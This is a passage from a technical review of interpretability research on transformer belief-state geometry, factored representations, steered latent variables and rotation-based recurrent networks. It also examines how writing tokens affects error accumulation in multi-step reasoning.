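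A third process emits two random digits and then their XOR. At the start, all four pairs of next digits are equally likely. After a first digit of 0, only the pairs 00 and 11 are possible. In both cases the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so a model that stored only its next prediction could not distinguish them. The transformer distinguished such cases. Distances between its representations matched distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95, and distances between next-token predictions with an R² of 0.31. Shai and colleagues found this geometry in the combined activations from all layers, but not in the final layer. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) finds that attention first builds a different fractal by adding weighted vectors within the simplex, and that the correct fractal appears in the final layer.

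A joint belief about several hidden variables can require a very large simplex. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five independent processes whose beliefs each vary in two dimensions. A joint belief would need 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need ten. The transformer ended up using about ten, and represented each process in its own subspace, orthogonal to the others.

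Keeping a separate belief about each variable loses information about how the variables are related. Two yes-or-no variables have four combinations, so joint beliefs about them fill a tetrahedron, while separate beliefs fill only a square. If the evidence shows only that the two variables are equal, each still has a probability of ½, so the separate beliefs don't record the equality. The square lacks the third dimension, which makes XOR readable. When the processes were not fully independent, the transformers learned separate beliefs first and added dimensions later in training.

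Evidence from natural-looking text is weaker. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) steered Gemma-2-2B along one of eight unrelated directions as it wrote. The directions were arranged in a ring, and the steering switched only between neighbours. A small transformer trained on the text represented the best possible belief about the active direction with an R² of 0.49. A control trained on text with random jumps between directions reached 0.41, so most of the score doesn't depend on learning the ring. A test of how the model arranged the eight directions gave more specific evidence. Jerpelea fitted a circle to the average activations for each direction, using only text from before the first switch. The true order fitted best out of 2,520 possible orders, but didn't stand out in the control.

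Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Gemma-2-9B for simplices without knowing what they might represent. A group of latents can look like a simplex when each latent just covers a different part of a space, so Levinson tested whether a position in the simplex predicted the next token better than any single latent did. Five of 13 candidate groups passed at least one version of this test, and none of the three random groups did. Only one of the five also had a positive steering score, which at 0.419 was not far above the best random group's 0.358, and Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

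### Rotations that keep track of order

Sung (2026), in *Robust Reasoning as a Symmetry-Protected Topological Phase*, builds a recurrent network whose state changes only by rotation:

h_t = U(x_t) h_{t−1}

Each input x_t selects a rotation matrix U. In three or more dimensions, the result of applying several rotations generally depends on their order. This makes rotations suitable for representing the group S3, the six ways to rearrange three objects, where order also matters. For example, swapping the first two objects in ABC and then the last two gives BCA, while the reverse order gives CAB.

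Sung trained several networks to combine five such rearrangements and then added noise. As the noise increased, the accuracy of a standard recurrent network and a transformer fell gradually, while the rotation network stayed perfect until the noise reached a threshold. In a second task, the networks tracked ten variables, which have about 3.6 million possible arrangements, through a series of swaps. The rotation network, trained on up to 50 swaps, was still 100% accurate after 5,000. A transformer with 65 times as many parameters fell to chance level, about 10%.

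Sung describes the rotation network as a topological phase of matter, in which logical states are protected like knots in a rope. Sung calls this an effective description rather than a claim about quantum physics, and the results don't require a topological explanation. A rotation preserves distances, so states that start well apart stay well apart, and small noise rarely moves one across a boundary. If a boundary is 1 unit away and the noise follows a bell curve, the error rate is 0.003% at a standard deviation of 0.25, 2.3% at 0.5 and 16% at 1. Accuracy therefore looks flat at low noise and falls as noise increases, even without a phase transition.

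The knot analogy is also misleading because the space of rotations is connected, so a continuous path leads from any state to any other without breaking anything. Sung's control, a recurrent network that rescales every state to length 1, failed under even slight noise. Its failure rules out fixed length as the explanation, but not preserved distances, because rescaling can still bring two states together.

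The success on long sequences mostly shows the benefit of a well-chosen architecture. Ten variables allow 45 different swaps, and one 32 × 32 matrix for each would take 46,080 parameters, which fits the roughly 46,000 that Sung reports. Once every matrix is right, the length of the sequence hardly matters. The transformer is a weak comparison for longer sequences because it had already failed on some lengths within its training range.

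Sung argues that attention handles order poorly because it adds vectors, and addition commutes. But a transformer can combine the results over many layers. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) finds evidence that language models fine-tuned on permutations learn to compose them in groups, in some cases using the permutations' parity.

### What writing a token does

A rotation neither shrinks nor enlarges an error, so noise that enters at every step accumulates. If the noise is independent from step to step, the total after 5,000 steps is about 32 times the total after five. Writing a token can interrupt this build-up. If the program always picks the most probable token, every activation in that token's cell of the output layer produces the same word. For example, a model writes "True" whether it gives that word a probability of 0.51 or 0.99, and the next step starts from the same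 word vector in both cases.

This rounding removes small errors but turns large ones into wrong words, which later steps may treat as correct. The risk grows with the number of steps. Ministral got all 31 nodes right in 98.0% of the trees, which would require about 99.93% accuracy per node if errors were independent. At 99% accuracy per node, only 73% of the trees would be free of errors.

Writing a result also makes it available earlier in the network. If a model finishes computing a value at layer 20, later tokens can use it only in the layers above. Once the model has written the value as a word, later tokens can use it from the first layers. This may explain much of Ministral's improvement from 59% to 99.2%. It may also explain why truth probes have trouble with multi-step arithmetic that the model reads without writing out the steps.

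Later tokens can still attend to the continuous activations behind a word the model has already written, so information that a decision was close may carry forward. In an ordinary transformer, though, the text determines these activations, so running the model on the same text again reproduces them. Jerpelea used this when generating the steered text, recomputing Gemma's activations without the steering after every token so that past steering could affect later words only through the words already written.
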